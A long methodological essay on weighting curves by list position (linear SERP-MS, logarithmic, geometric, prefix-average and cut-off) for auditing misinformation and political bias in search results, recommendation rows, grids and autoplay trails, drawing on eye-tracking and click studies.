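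The shuffled lists give a rough idea of how much weighting could change the results. If clicks are used as a proxy for looks, the top slot of six has a weight of 0.189 / (6 × 0.123), or about 26%, on Sowiport and 31% on JabRef, compared with 17% under equal weights. If each list contains one category item and it is always at the top, weighting raises the category's share from 17% to 26% or 31%. If the item appears in each slot equally often, the average share is 17% under any of these weights. Some of the extra clicks at the top may come from trust, in which case the true weights are closer to equal and the increase for an item always at the top is smaller.

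A change from 17% to 31% would matter in most audits, but it occurs only when a category always comes first. Most differences in exposure could also arise because some items never make the list. Rezk and colleagues cite research on search systems that first select candidates and then order them, which found that selection affected exposure more than order did. Weighting by slot can't correct an inaccurate count of what was on the list.

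### When the order changes people's minds

The experiments described so far measure looks, clicks and votes. Auditors of political content and misinformation usually care about these because they might affect beliefs. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested that directly in a set of experiments. They reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters, and named this the search engine manipulation effect.

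The 2017 replication is a good test of whether order matters, because all participants had access to the same pages. The researchers collected real web pages about the two main candidates in the 2015 British election, David Cameron and Ed Miliband, and kept the 15 that most favoured each. One group got these 30 pages ranked from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband. Another got the reverse order, and a third got pages that alternated between the two candidates. Participants first read neutral biographies and said how they would vote. They then searched for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that showed six results per page, and said again how they would vote.

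An equal-weight audit of the full list would have given all three groups the same score, since half the results favoured each candidate. Yet in the two groups with a biased order, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment. This doesn't mean that 39% of people changed their vote. The figure is

(number choosing the favoured candidate after − number before) / number before.

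Because the two groups were the same size and favoured opposite candidates, about half of the participants would have started on the favoured side. A 39% increase raises that share to about 70%. The alternating order didn't produce the effect.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same design for three other topics, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong views. The increases were 25.0% for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% for fracking, and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. In the artificial intelligence experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw a biased order began on the favoured side (50%) and 155 ended there (63%). Because these experiments share a lead researcher and a method with the earlier ones, they are weaker evidence than a test by independent researchers would be.

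Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, ran such a test and got a different result. They noticed that the first page of results in the earlier experiments had favoured one side, so it was unclear whether people gave more credence to higher results or simply hadn't seen the others. In a preregistered study, they showed people with mild opinions ten results, half for and half against, on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. They ordered the results with one of three levels of bias. Most people's attitudes moved, but by about the same amount whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people drifted towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

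The two sets of results fit together if order changes opinions mainly by changing what people read. With 30 results on five pages, a biased order can hide one side almost completely. With ten results on one page, enough people may reach both sides for the order to make little difference. This explanation supports weighting slots by how likely people are to examine them, and it counts against adding extra weight on the theory that higher results are more persuasive once read. It also suggests that in a list of ten, attention can fall with position but too little to affect what people believe. This inference is tentative, because one study that finds no effect can't rule out a small one.

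For an auditor, the manipulation experiments are best read as an upper bound on the effect of ranking. The lists were perfectly sorted by political slant, which real lists rarely are. Participants couldn't change the query, mostly knew little about Miliband, and answered right after searching. Of the participants, 85.9% were in the United States, so hardly any could have voted in the election they were reading about.

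### How well anyone knows the curve

This evidence strongly suggests that attention tends to decline down a single-column list, but it is much less help in choosing the weights. The estimates above include a ratio of 9 to 1 between the first and tenth search results, a ratio of 5 to 1 between the top and lower parts of a page of 100 stories, and a top slot with 1.5 to 1.9 times the average click rate in a list of six. They differ in what they measure and what they compare, and none comes from a page that a content auditor is likely to study.

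Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* why outsiders can't easily measure attention on a platform. Platforms keep click data private, and clicks only approximate what people see. Eye-tracking is expensive, and results from Google may not apply elsewhere because attention depends on a site's design and on what people are doing there. For example, a recruiter might read dozens of résumés in a sitting, while someone looking up a fact stops at the first good answer. Sapiezynski and colleagues expect people to read all of a list if it is short enough.

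Attention seems to fall steeply down a list of search results because a searcher has a question and can leave once a result answers it. Jeunen points out that people browse short-video feeds for entertainment and will often like a post and keep scrolling, so models of attention built for search describe such feeds badly. Top-to-bottom reading and the break at the edge of the screen probably carry over to a column of recommended videos, because they depend on the layout. But people probably don't leave after a satisfying video at the same rate as searchers do after a satisfying result, because that rate depends on having a question to answer.

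The curve can also change on the same page when the items change. In the eye-tracking study, people who got Google's results in reverse looked at significantly more of them, and the average slot they clicked on moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They kept reading because the top results were poor. Shuffling may also make people read further than they normally would, because a shuffled list has worse items at the top than the platform's own list. Random order gives a clean estimate of how attention falls on shuffled lists, but that curve may be flatter than the one for the lists an auditor has collected.

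Labels can also shift attention. In one version of the election experiment, Epstein and colleagues marked each search result with the candidate it favoured. Clicks and reading time jumped at the sixteenth result, where the ranking switched from one candidate to the other. A curve that falls steadily from the top could not have predicted this jump. A platform's warning labels on misinformation might cause similar jumps around the items an audit is counting.

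The uncertainty matters because different plausible curves may lead to different verdicts. Sapiezynski and colleagues tried different attention curves on data from a résumé search engine, a dating service and a web search engine, and found that the same ranking could appear biased in favour of a group under some curves and against it under others. An auditor who accepts the first three premises therefore still has to defend a particular curve, preferably with measurements from the same kind of page.

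## Weighting curves and the scores built on them

Few auditors have attention measurements from the page they are studying, so most borrow an existing weighting curve. Several of these curves come from information retrieval, the field that evaluates search engines. In that field, x_r indicates whether the result in slot r is relevant to the query. Auditors replace relevance with the category label.

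A curve usually starts as a rule that gives slot r a raw weight g(r). Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1:

w_r = g(r) / (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)).

Only the ratios between the raw weights matter. If the audit is about what people see, those ratios should match the ratios between the examination probabilities, so choosing a curve means choosing a model of how readers look through the list. In the curves that Rampisela lists for fairness research, and in all those below, the chance that a reader looks at an item depends only on its slot. The curves also require a single ordered list, so a homepage made of rows needs a two-level score that weights both the row and the position within it.

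### Linear weights and SERP-MS

The linear curve gives slot r a raw weight of n − r + 1. In a list of ten, the weights run 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and they add up to 55. In general they add up to n(n + 1)/2. With stance labels, this curve produces the search result page misinformation score:

SERP-MS = Σ x_r (n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2].

Hussein, Juneja and Mitra introduced the score in their 2020 audit of conspiracy videos on YouTube. Juneja (2023) included that audit in the thesis *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* and calculated the score from the top ten of the twenty search results the bots had collected. The score runs from −1, when all ten videos debunk misinformation, to +1, when all ten promote it.

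The formula is sometimes miscopied. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023), an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, gives the denominator as n(n + 1), without halving it, but still gives the range as −1 to +1. Under the printed formula, ten promoting videos would score 55/110, or 0.5, and no list could score higher. An auditor can catch this kind of error by labelling every item 1 and checking that the score comes to 1. The missing 2 can't change the sign of a score, so it doesn't affect the audit's main result for search, that the average score was negative (leaning towards debunking) for 84 of 88 queries. But if the calculation followed the printed formula, the scores are half as large as they should be and aren't comparable in size with scores from other audits.

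This curve weights slots as if ten people started at the top of a ten-item list and one of them stopped after each slot. All ten see slot 1, nine see slot 2, and only one sees slot 10, for a total of 55 views. Category items get 15 of those views on List A (ten at slot 1 and five at slot 6) and 15 on List B (seven at slot 4, six at slot 5 and two at slot 9), so both lists score 15/55, or 27.3%.

The tie reflects a general property of the linear curve. For yes-or-no labels, the score depends only on the number of category items, m, and their average slot, r̄:

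share = m(n + 1 − r̄) / [n(n + 1)/2].

List A has two category items at an average slot of 3.5, and List B has three at an average slot of 6. The lists tie because 2 × 7.5 and 3 × 5 are both 15. Moving one category item up a slot and another down a slot never changes the score, even if the first item reaches the top of the page.

The slope of a linear curve also depends on how many results the auditor collects. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) compared COVID-19 misinformation in YouTube searches from the United States and South Africa, and calculated the linear score for the top 10 results and for longer lists up to the top 50. Slot 1 counts ten times as much as slot 10 in the top-10 version, but only 1.2 times as much in the top-50 version (50 against 41). The same people are searching in both cases, so at most one of these ratios can match their attention. Tomlein and colleagues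 consider SERP-MS suited to longer, ordered lists and the plain average to shorter, unordered ones. Using SERP-MS for ordered lists is sensible, but a linear curve distinguishes less between the top slots as the list gets longer, and those are the slots where the evidence for a drop in attention is best.

### Averaging the prefix shares

A steeper curve comes from Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), who in *Quantifying Search Bias* adapted average precision, a standard relevance score. They start with the equal-weight share of the first k slots:

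B(k) = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_k) / k.

They then average these prefix shares over every k from 1 to n, and call the result the output bias:

output bias = [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)] / n.

The item in slot 1 contributes to every prefix, while the item in slot n contributes only to the last. Collecting the terms for each slot gives its weight:

w_r = [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n] / n.

In a list of ten, slot 1 gets 29.3% of the weight, slot 2 gets 19.3% and slot 10 gets 1%. List A scores 35.7% and List B scores 21.5%.

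The ten people who stop one after another can stand behind this curve too. The difference lies in how the auditor averages them. The linear curve pools their looks, so somebody who reads all ten items counts ten times as much as somebody who reads one. The prefix average works out each person's own share first and then averages the people. One of the ten saw only the top of List A, and for that person the page was 100% category. That person counts as much as the one who read to the bottom and saw 20%. An auditor who wants to know how much of all viewing goes to a category should pool the looks, and one who wants to know how slanted the page was for the average visitor should average the people. (Any curve that never rises down the list can be written as some mixture of prefix shares, which becomes useful when reporting results.)

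Kulshrestha and colleagues also drop any item that has no label and move everything below it up a slot. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* instead gives removed videos a score of 0, which keeps the other videos in their places but treats the missing ones as neutral. This affected less than 1% of its data. Under a steep curve, though, a single missing item can matter a good deal. If it was in slot 1 of ten, moving the others up gives 29.3% of the weight to an item that people actually saw second, while scoring it 0 gives the same weight to a neutral score.

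### Input, output and ranking bias on Twitter

Kulshrestha and colleagues wanted to know whether slanted search results come from the ranking system or from the material it has to rank. They define the input bias as the plain average over all the tweets that match a query. It is the slant a user would see, on average, if Twitter showed matching tweets at random. The ranking bias is the rest:

ranking bias = output bias − input bias.

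They tested this during a week in December 2015 that included a Republican and a Democratic primary debate. Every ten minutes, they saved the top 20 search results for 25 queries: the names of 17 presidential candidates and eight phrases referring to the debates. For the input, they collected more than 8.2 million matching tweets from Twitter's live stream. Scores run from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic).

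| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates (average of 3) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Republican candidates (average of 14) | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |

On average, the ranking moved results towards the candidate's own party. Tweets about Republicans leaned slightly Democratic overall, but the top results leaned Republican. For four Republicans, including Trump, the ranking moved results away from their party. The effect also varied with the wording of the query. The ranking made results for "republican debate" more Democratic (from 0.27 to 0.53) and results for "rep debate" less Democratic (from 0.40 to 0.31).

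Popularity seems to explain much of the slant. When the researchers sorted the same tweets by retweets alone, the ranking bias was similar (−0.46 for Bush, compared with −0.40 under Twitter's own ranking). So Twitter could have produced most of the slant without using political information.

The labels describe the political leaning of the person who wrote the tweet, which the researchers inferred from the accounts that person followed. The inferred leanings matched what ordinary users said about their own politics about 86% of the time, but they were a poor guide to the content of mildly partisan tweets. Trump's results can also score as Democratic without showing Democratic views on policy. In the sample of such tweets that the researchers print, people mostly mock or criticise him.

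The ranking bias itself combines two things. Twitter chose 20 tweets out of all those that matched, and it also put those 20 in order. An auditor can separate the steps by adding the plain average of the 20 results in between:

ranking bias = (output bias − plain average of the 20) + (plain average of the 20 − input bias).

Only the first bracket, which measures order, depends on the weighting curve. The second measures selection. Without this split, a reader can't tell how much a figure like Bush's −0.40 depends on the curve. The effect could be large, since the prefix average gives the first five of 20 slots 58% of the weight.

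### Logarithmic weights

Discounted cumulative gain is one of the most common scores for ranked search results. It divides each result's relevance by a logarithm of its slot, so that

g(r) = 1 / log2(1 + r).

The raw weights start at 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, and fall to 0.29 at slot 10. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect a share, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same number. List A scores 29.8% and List B scores 24.6%.

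Read as examination probabilities, these weights imply that people become less likely to stop the further they get, which is rather odd. Only 63% of people go on from slot 1 to slot 2, but 96% of those who reach slot 9 go on to slot 10. That might suit a page where many visitors leave immediately and the rest keep browsing, but auditors usually choose the curve because it is familiar from search evaluation.

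Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the curve is much too flat on long lists. Hardly anyone reads search results as evenly as the curve implies. Slot 1 weighs only about ten times as much as slot 1,000, so the last ten results in a list of a thousand together count about as much as the first. In a list of 100, the last eight together outweigh the first.

This matters more in longer lists. In a list of 100, the logarithmic curve puts about 22% of the weight on the first ten slots and 78% on the other ninety. A geometric curve with p = 0.8, which the next part explains, puts 89% on the first ten. If a platform put misinformation in every slot except the first ten, an auditor would report a misinformation share of 78% under the logarithmic curve and 11% under the geometric one. A list of ten has no slots beyond the tenth, and the shares under the two curves differ by only 0.1 percentage points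 on List A and 0.2 on List B.

Their other complaint, which applies to lists of any length, is that the logarithmic curve has no parameter to adjust. An auditor who learns that people on a site read further than expected can only account for this by choosing a different curve.

### Geometric weights

The geometric curve does have a parameter. After each item, the reader goes on to the next with probability p and otherwise stops, so the chance of reaching slot r is

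g(r) = p^(r−1).

Rank-biased precision, another relevance score, is based on this reader. Rampisela describes p as the user's patience and cites fairness studies that set it at 0.8 and at 0.5. On an endless list, the reader reads 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is five items for p = 0.8 and two for p = 0.5.

With p = 0.8, List A scores 29.7% and List B scores 24.4%. With p = 0.5, they score 51.6% and 9.6%. As p approaches 1, the weights become almost equal and List B scores higher. The lists score the same at a p of about 0.86, where people read seven items on average. An auditor who knew only that people read "several" items couldn't say which list exposes them to more of the category. Sapiezynski and colleagues use this dependence in their Viable-Λ test, which looks for values of the parameter that would make a ranking fair.

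Rank-biased precision must be rescaled before it can serve as a share. Its usual formula multiplies each weight by 1 − p, which makes the weights sum to 1 over an endless list. Over ten slots with p = 0.8, they sum to only 0.893. The missing 0.107 belongs to items below slot 10, which the auditor never collected. List A scores 26.6% under the usual formula, but its score over an endless list could be anywhere from 26.6% to 37.3%, depending on those items. Dividing by 0.893 gives the 29.7% above, which is equivalent to assuming that users never go past slot 10.

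A parameter is an advantage only if the auditor has some basis for setting it. To measure how much YouTube personalises search results, Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of lists with rank-biased overlap, a similarity score whose parameter p controls how much the top slots count. An earlier audit had estimated p from Google's click-through rates. Juneja and colleagues had no such rates for YouTube, so they set p to 1, which counts differences in every slot equally. Yet in the same paper they scored misinformation with linear weights, which count higher slots more, although they had no YouTube data to support those weights either.

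### Cut-offs

A cut-off at k gives each of the first k slots a weight of 1/k and the rest a weight of zero. Researchers in information retrieval call the resulting score precision at k. This weighting models people who read exactly k items and then leave.

Auditors often choose k = 10 because people seldom go past the first page of search results. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (Gezici, Lipani and colleagues, 2021) cites figures that put more than 70% of clicks on that page, and *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* cites a 2013 figure of 95% of traffic to justify concentrating on YouTube's top ten. These figures make a reasonable case for leaving out slot 40, but they don't justify counting slot 10 as much as slot 1, as a plain cut-off does.

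The weakness of a cut-off is the sudden drop in weight at its edge. Counting the top three gives List A 33% and List B 0%, while counting the top five gives List A 20% and List B 40%. Across every possible cut-off k, List A is ahead at 1, 2 and 3, List B at 5, 9 and 10, and they tie elsewhere. An auditor with a preferred answer could find a plausible k to support it. But anyone can understand and check the statement that two of the first five recommendations were misinformation, which isn't true of a score of 27.3% under linear weights.

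Every auditor has to stop collecting at some slot. The choice of cut-off matters a lot with a logarithmic or linear curve, but it hardly matters with a steep one, because the slots beyond it would have had little weight anyway.

### The two lists under every curve

The curves in this table are in order of how much slot 1 counts relative to slot 10, with the cut-offs at the end.

| Curve | Weight of slot 1 | Slot 1 relative to slot 10 | List A | List B |
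|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.0% | 1 to 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Logarithmic | 22.0% | 3.5 to 1 | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 22.4% | 7.5 to 1 | 29.7% | 24.4% |
| Linear | 18.2% | 10 to 1 | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Prefix average | 29.3% | 29 to 1 | 35.7% | 21.5% |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 50.0% | 512 to 1 | 51.6% | 9.6% |
| Top three | 33.3% | No weight on slot 10 | 33% | 0% |
| Top five | 20.0% | No weight on slot 10 | 20% | 40% |

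The ratio of the first slot's weight to the last slot's is a poor guide to a list's score. The linear curve has a higher ratio than the logarithmic one, but it also gives List B a higher score. It falls slowly at first, so it leaves a lot of weight on slots 4 and 5, where List B has two of its three category items, whereas most of the logarithmic curve's drop comes immediately after slot 1. Describing a curve only as "top-heavy" therefore tells readers very little about how it affects scores.

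The click experiments in the previous section allow a rough check on which curves are plausible. When researchers in Dublin reversed Google's results, the corrected ratio between the top and bottom slots was about 9 to 1, which is between the ratios for the geometric curve with p = 0.8 and the linear curve. In the shuffled lists of six articles, the top slot received 26% of the clicks on Sowiport and 31% on JabRef. The geometric curve with p = 0.8 gives that slot 27% of the weight, the linear curve 29%, the logarithmic curve 30%, the prefix average 41%, and the geometric curve with p = 0.5 51%.

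The two steepest curves therefore look too steep for those pages. The mismatch is probably larger than the measured one, because clicks tend to exaggerate how much more people look at the top. This is weak evidence about a page of recommended videos, but it counts against using the prefix average or p = 0.5 by default. An auditor who prefers either should have a reason specific to the site.

### Stance bias on Google and Bing

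Gezici and colleagues applied three of these curves to the same data. They took 57 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics from ProCon.org, such as "Should Abortion Be Legal?", and submitted them to the news searches of Google and Bing. Three crowd workers labelled each of the top ten results as for, against, neutral or not relevant. The workers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35), which is common for this task.

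For each list, the researchers calculate one score for the articles in favour and another for those against, using the same curve f, and subtract:

bias = f(for) − f(against).

Gezici and colleagues use three versions of f, which are precision at ten, discounted cumulative gain over ten results, and rank-biased precision with p = 0.8. Subtracting in this way is equivalent to labelling articles +1, −1 or 0 and adding up the weighted labels, so with precision at ten the bias is the same as the normalised score from the YouTube audits. An unbiased list scores 0, so the standard is an even split, whatever the balance of evidence or of published articles. They accept that this standard wouldn't suit questions with a settled factual answer.

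They then average over topics in two ways. The mean bias keeps the signs, so it shows whether an engine leans in one direction overall, but opposite leanings cancel out. If an engine returns eight articles for and two against on one topic, and two for and eight against on another, the biases are +0.6 and −0.6 and the mean is 0, although both lists were lopsided. The mean absolute bias drops the signs before averaging and comes to 0.6. It doesn't show which side the engine favours, so the researchers report both means.

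Taking absolute values doesn't stop results that support misinformation from cancelling out those that oppose it within a single list. In the COVID-19 audit, 31.55% of the top-ten results supported misinformation and 36.03% opposed it, and the linear scores stayed close to −0.05.

The mean absolute bias also has a floor set by chance. Gezici and colleagues write that an unbiased engine would score 0, which is true only if every list splits evenly. If each of ten results took a side by coin toss, the mean absolute bias under equal weights would be about 0.25. Neutral articles, the largest group in their data, lower this floor but don't remove it. A steeper curve raises the floor because each score depends mainly on fewer results.

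Neither engine's mean stance bias differed significantly from zero. The results changed when the researchers converted stance into ideology, counting an article in favour of legal abortion as liberal and one in favour of the embargo on Cuba as conservative. The table shows each published score divided by the highest value its formula can reach with ten results, so that the three curves can be compared. Negative scores indicate a liberal bias.

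| Ideological bias | Precision at ten | Logarithmic | Geometric, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, engine 1 | −0.137 | −0.138 | −0.140 |
| Mean, engine 2 | −0.129 | −0.145 | −0.155 |
| Mean absolute, engine 1 | 0.258 | 0.308 | 0.324 |
| Mean absolute, engine 2 | 0.218 | 0.230 | 0.242 |

Both engines lean liberal by about the same amount under every curve, and the lean is statistically significant each time. The gap between the engines' absolute biases does depend on the curve. It is 0.040 and not significant under equal weights, but it roughly doubles to 0.078 and 0.082 under the other two curves and becomes significant.

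Gezici and colleagues conclude that somebody who always reads all ten results may perceive the same bias on both engines, while somebody who looks only near the top may find engine 1 more biased. The first claim goes a little too far, since a difference that fails a significance test isn't necessarily zero. They also count irrelevant articles as 0, which makes a list look more balanced, and engine 2 returned more of them (26% of its results, compared with 15% for engine 1). Dividing each engine's absolute bias by its relevance score under the same curve roughly corrects for this, though the relevance scores also cover topics without a clear ideological side. The corrected bias is about 0.30 for both engines under equal weights, but about 0.06 higher for engine 1 under the logarithmic and geometric curves. The comparison therefore does seem to depend on position, with the two engines about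 equally one-sided across all relevant results but engine 1 more so near the top.

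## Pages without a single order: short lists, rows, autoplay and endless feeds

Every weighting curve described so far needs a single list that people read from the top. Search results come close to that, but audits also collect rows of thumbnails, grids, autoplaying videos and feeds with no last item. "Slot 4" means something different on each. Before choosing a curve, an auditor has to work out what counts as a slot on the page and whether attention falls from one slot to the next.

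### Short lists

Tomlein and colleagues gave equal weights to YouTube's recommendations, but not to its search results, because they considered a plain average "suited for unordered, shorter lists". The list beside a YouTube video normally has 20 videos, so it doesn't fit that description well. When they measured how viewing history changed the results, they scored the top ten recommendations and the top ten search results, so neither list was shorter.

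This list also has an order. Its first item is the "up next" video, which differed sharply from the rest. In the 2019 data that Tomlein and colleagues used for comparison, 77% of up-next videos on the vaccine topic debunked misinformation, against 29% of the first six recommendations overall. The other five must therefore have averaged about 19%. By 2021 the figures had dropped to 19% for the up-next video and about 7% for the other five. The equal-weight score for all six worsened by 0.28, while the up-next video's score worsened by 0.68 (from −0.76 to −0.08). Equal weights may still suit this list, but they need a justification other than a lack of order.

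A short list is a better reason to weight every slot equally. Sapiezynski and colleagues do so because they assume that people read all of a list if it is short enough. They cite Miller's law, the idea that working memory holds roughly seven things. But a limit on what people can remember is little evidence of what they look at. Someone can glance over twenty thumbnails without remembering them, or stop after two because the second looked good. In the digital library experiment, the slot strongly affected clicks even in lists of six. People can look at an item without clicking on it, so this doesn't refute the assumption, but it suggests that seven isn't a safe threshold.

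The assumption also causes a problem for Sapiezynski and colleagues' own test, which compares a group's share of attention with a benchmark, usually its share of the list. With that benchmark, equal weights make the two shares identical, so any list the auditor classifies as short passes.

The number of items that fit on the screen at once probably matters more than the length of the list. The best recent evidence for this comes from pages made of rows.

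### Rows

Amazon's homepage stacks several rows of products under headings such as "Inspired by your shopping trends". To audit it for vaccine misinformation, Hussein and Eldardiry (2020), in *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, extended SERP-MS to two dimensions and called the result FSERP-MS (the F stands for "federated"). They score each row with linear weights and then average the rows, again with linear weights. On a page with m rows of n items, the item in row i and slot r gets the weight

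w = (m − i + 1) / [m(m + 1)/2] × (n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2].

With three rows of four items, the row weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the slot weights are 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10. Multiplying them gives:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Row 2 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Row 3 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

The first item in the bottom row (0.067) counts for more than the last item in the top row (0.050). That would make sense if people scanned down the left edge of the page and only occasionally read across.

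Eye-tracking data can be used to check the weights FSERP-MS assigns. In *RecGaze*, de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues (2025) published eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films on a desktop page modelled on Netflix. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, one genre per row. Five films in a row were visible at a time, and clicking an arrow replaced them with the next five. The researchers put the genres in random order but sorted the films within each row by popularity. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) counted how often people looked at each position on 2,375 of these screens. The table compares their results for four positions with the weights FSERP-MS would assign, setting the top-left film to 1.

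| Position | Screens on which people looked at it | Looks relative to top left | FSERP-MS, counting 5 films per row | FSERP-MS, counting all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, slot 1 | 2,157 (91%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1, slot 5 | 1,995 (84%) | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Row 6, slot 1 | 1,363 (57%) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Row 6, slot 5 | 1,097 (46%) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Under FSERP-MS, an auditor who collected only the five visible films would give row 6, slot 1 two and a half times the weight of row 1, slot 5. People looked at row 1, slot 5 about one and a half times as often as row 6, slot 1. If the auditor collected all 15 films, this ratio would be almost exactly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel: the score falls too fast both across and down the page. The errors don't cancel at the bottom right, where the last film in row 10 gets 1/150 of the top-left weight. People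 looked at every position on the page on at least 250 screens, more than a tenth of the top-left figure.

Attention barely falls across the visible part of a row. In the top row, people looked at the five films, in order, on 91%, 79%, 80%, 82% and 84% of screens. Equal weights, as assumed for short lists, are therefore much closer to these figures than linear weights, which would give the first film five times the weight of the fifth.

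*Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings to follow people's eyes from film to film, and found that the direction reversed after the fifth film. People usually looked at the fifth film, clicked the arrow at the right edge, looked first at whichever film slid into the same place, and then worked back to the left. Slot 9 got the most looks in the second set of five, although FSERP-MS gives slot 6 more weight than slot 9. Hussein and Eldardiry collected the first 20 items in each Amazon row. If Amazon had shown five at a time, 57% of each row's weight would have gone to products that were out of sight until somebody swiped.

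The downward half of the score matches people's behaviour better. People moved down the page about twice as often as up, and in the middle rows they skipped a row only about once for every ten moves to a neighbouring one, though they often went back and forth between the top two rows. Across the five visible films, row 1 got 1.6 times as many looks and 2.5 times as many clicks as row 6, and FSERP-MS gives row 1 twice the weight of row 6.

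That gap between looks and clicks resembles the trust bias found in search results. In the second column, people clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in row 1, but only 1.3% in row 6. Kang and colleagues conclude that position affects whether people click on a film they have looked at. Their significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because all participants saw the same 30 screens. Only 30 films appeared in the second column of row 1, and a few appealing ones could account for part of the difference.

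FSERP-MS has a separate problem when rows differ in length. A row's weight depends only on its place on the page, so if the top row of a three-row page holds a single product, that product gets half of the total weight. An auditor can avoid this by weighting individual positions and then dividing by the sum of the weights.

No ready-made curve for rows has replaced it. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, describes N2DCG as the only measure designed for such pages, and it too assumes that attention falls from left to right. Kang's own version, fitted to the eye-tracking data, was under review. For a desktop page like the one in this study, a reasonable stopgap is to weight items equally within the visible part of a row, give less weight to anything that needs a swipe, and lower the weights gently from row to row. Most participants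 were in their twenties or thirties, and all were choosing films, so the figures may not apply to phones or to people browsing the news.

The best evidence for phones comes from clicks. *An F-shape Click Model for Information Retrieval on Multi-block Mobile Pages* (2022) found that clicks fell from block to block and within each block, which supports multiplying a weight for the block's position by a weight for the item's position within it. But people clicked more in vertical blocks than in horizontal ones, so a block's position isn't enough to set its weight.

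### Grids

A grid usually displays one ranked list that wraps at the edge of the screen. In a grid with four columns, the fifth-ranked item sits directly under the first. A weighting curve that runs straight from rank 1 to rank 12 doesn't account for this layout.

*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimated how likely users of the travel site Viator were to look at each cell in its product grid, using a language model's relevance ratings to separate an item's appeal from its position. The top-left cell had the highest probability. In the second row, however, the probability rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, and in the third row, which most people have to scroll to, left and right hardly differed. These estimates depend on the model's relevance ratings, so they are weaker evidence than recorded eye movements, but they too show attention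 increasing at the right edge.

People searching for one particular image may behave differently. *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search* (2018) found that people skipped at least one image between successive looks more than half the time. *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* (2025) found no clear advantage for the middle columns in grids of video stills. It suggests that the target's appearance and its neighbours matter more than its position in the grid. If that also applies to recommended videos, a striking thumbnail could matter more than any weight based on position.

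The same item can also appear in different positions on different devices. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) distinguishes two ways sites fit a grid to a narrower screen. Some re-wrap the list, so that the third item in a row of four moves to the start of the second row when only two columns fit. Others truncate each row, so that the third and fourth items disappear. If a site truncates three rows of four in this way, an auditor who collects the desktop page and weights all twelve items counts six that a phone user never received. Auditors should therefore record the width of the browser window and the coordinates of each item as well as its slot.

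### The video that plays by itself

On a video site with autoplay, the first recommendation plays unless the viewer stops it, while the others play only if the viewer selects them. An examination probability can't describe this difference, because the up-next video can start without anyone having looked at its thumbnail.

If the audit is about what people watch, the auditor can model the two routes separately. Suppose a fraction a of viewers let the next video play and the rest choose from the list with weights w_r. The category's share of the next videos watched is then

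a x_1 + (1 − a) Σ w_r x_r.

If half of viewers let autoplay run and the other half choose evenly among six recommendations, slot 1 gets 58% of the weight and each of the others gets 8%. Neither a linear nor a logarithmic curve can reproduce these weights, because they drop once after slot 1 and then stay level. With these invented proportions, the vaccine topic scores −0.52 in 2019 and about −0.04 in 2021, a much larger change than equal weights show.

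The right value of a depends on the site, the device and the viewer's settings, and an outside auditor is unlikely to know it. Reporting the up-next video separately from the rest of the list avoids having to guess. Tomlein and colleagues did so for this topic, which is why the calculation is possible. (Even a watched video may not be a seen one, since autoplay also runs when nobody is in the room.)

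### Trails and graphs

Autoplay also creates a list, made up of the videos played one after another. Juneja and colleagues recruited 99 YouTube users to install a browser extension that opened a "seed" video about the 2020 US election. The extension played the video for two minutes, clicked on the up-next video and repeated this until it had followed five recommendations. They scored these trails with the same linear formula as search results, using depth in the trail as the rank, so steps 1 to 5 have weights of 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%.

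Weights that fall with each step are clearly justified on a trail, because nobody reaches step 4 without passing through the first three. The linear weights assume that a fifth of the original viewers leave after each step. That rate is a guess, but the weights should fall if the question is how much misinformation a passive viewer would watch.

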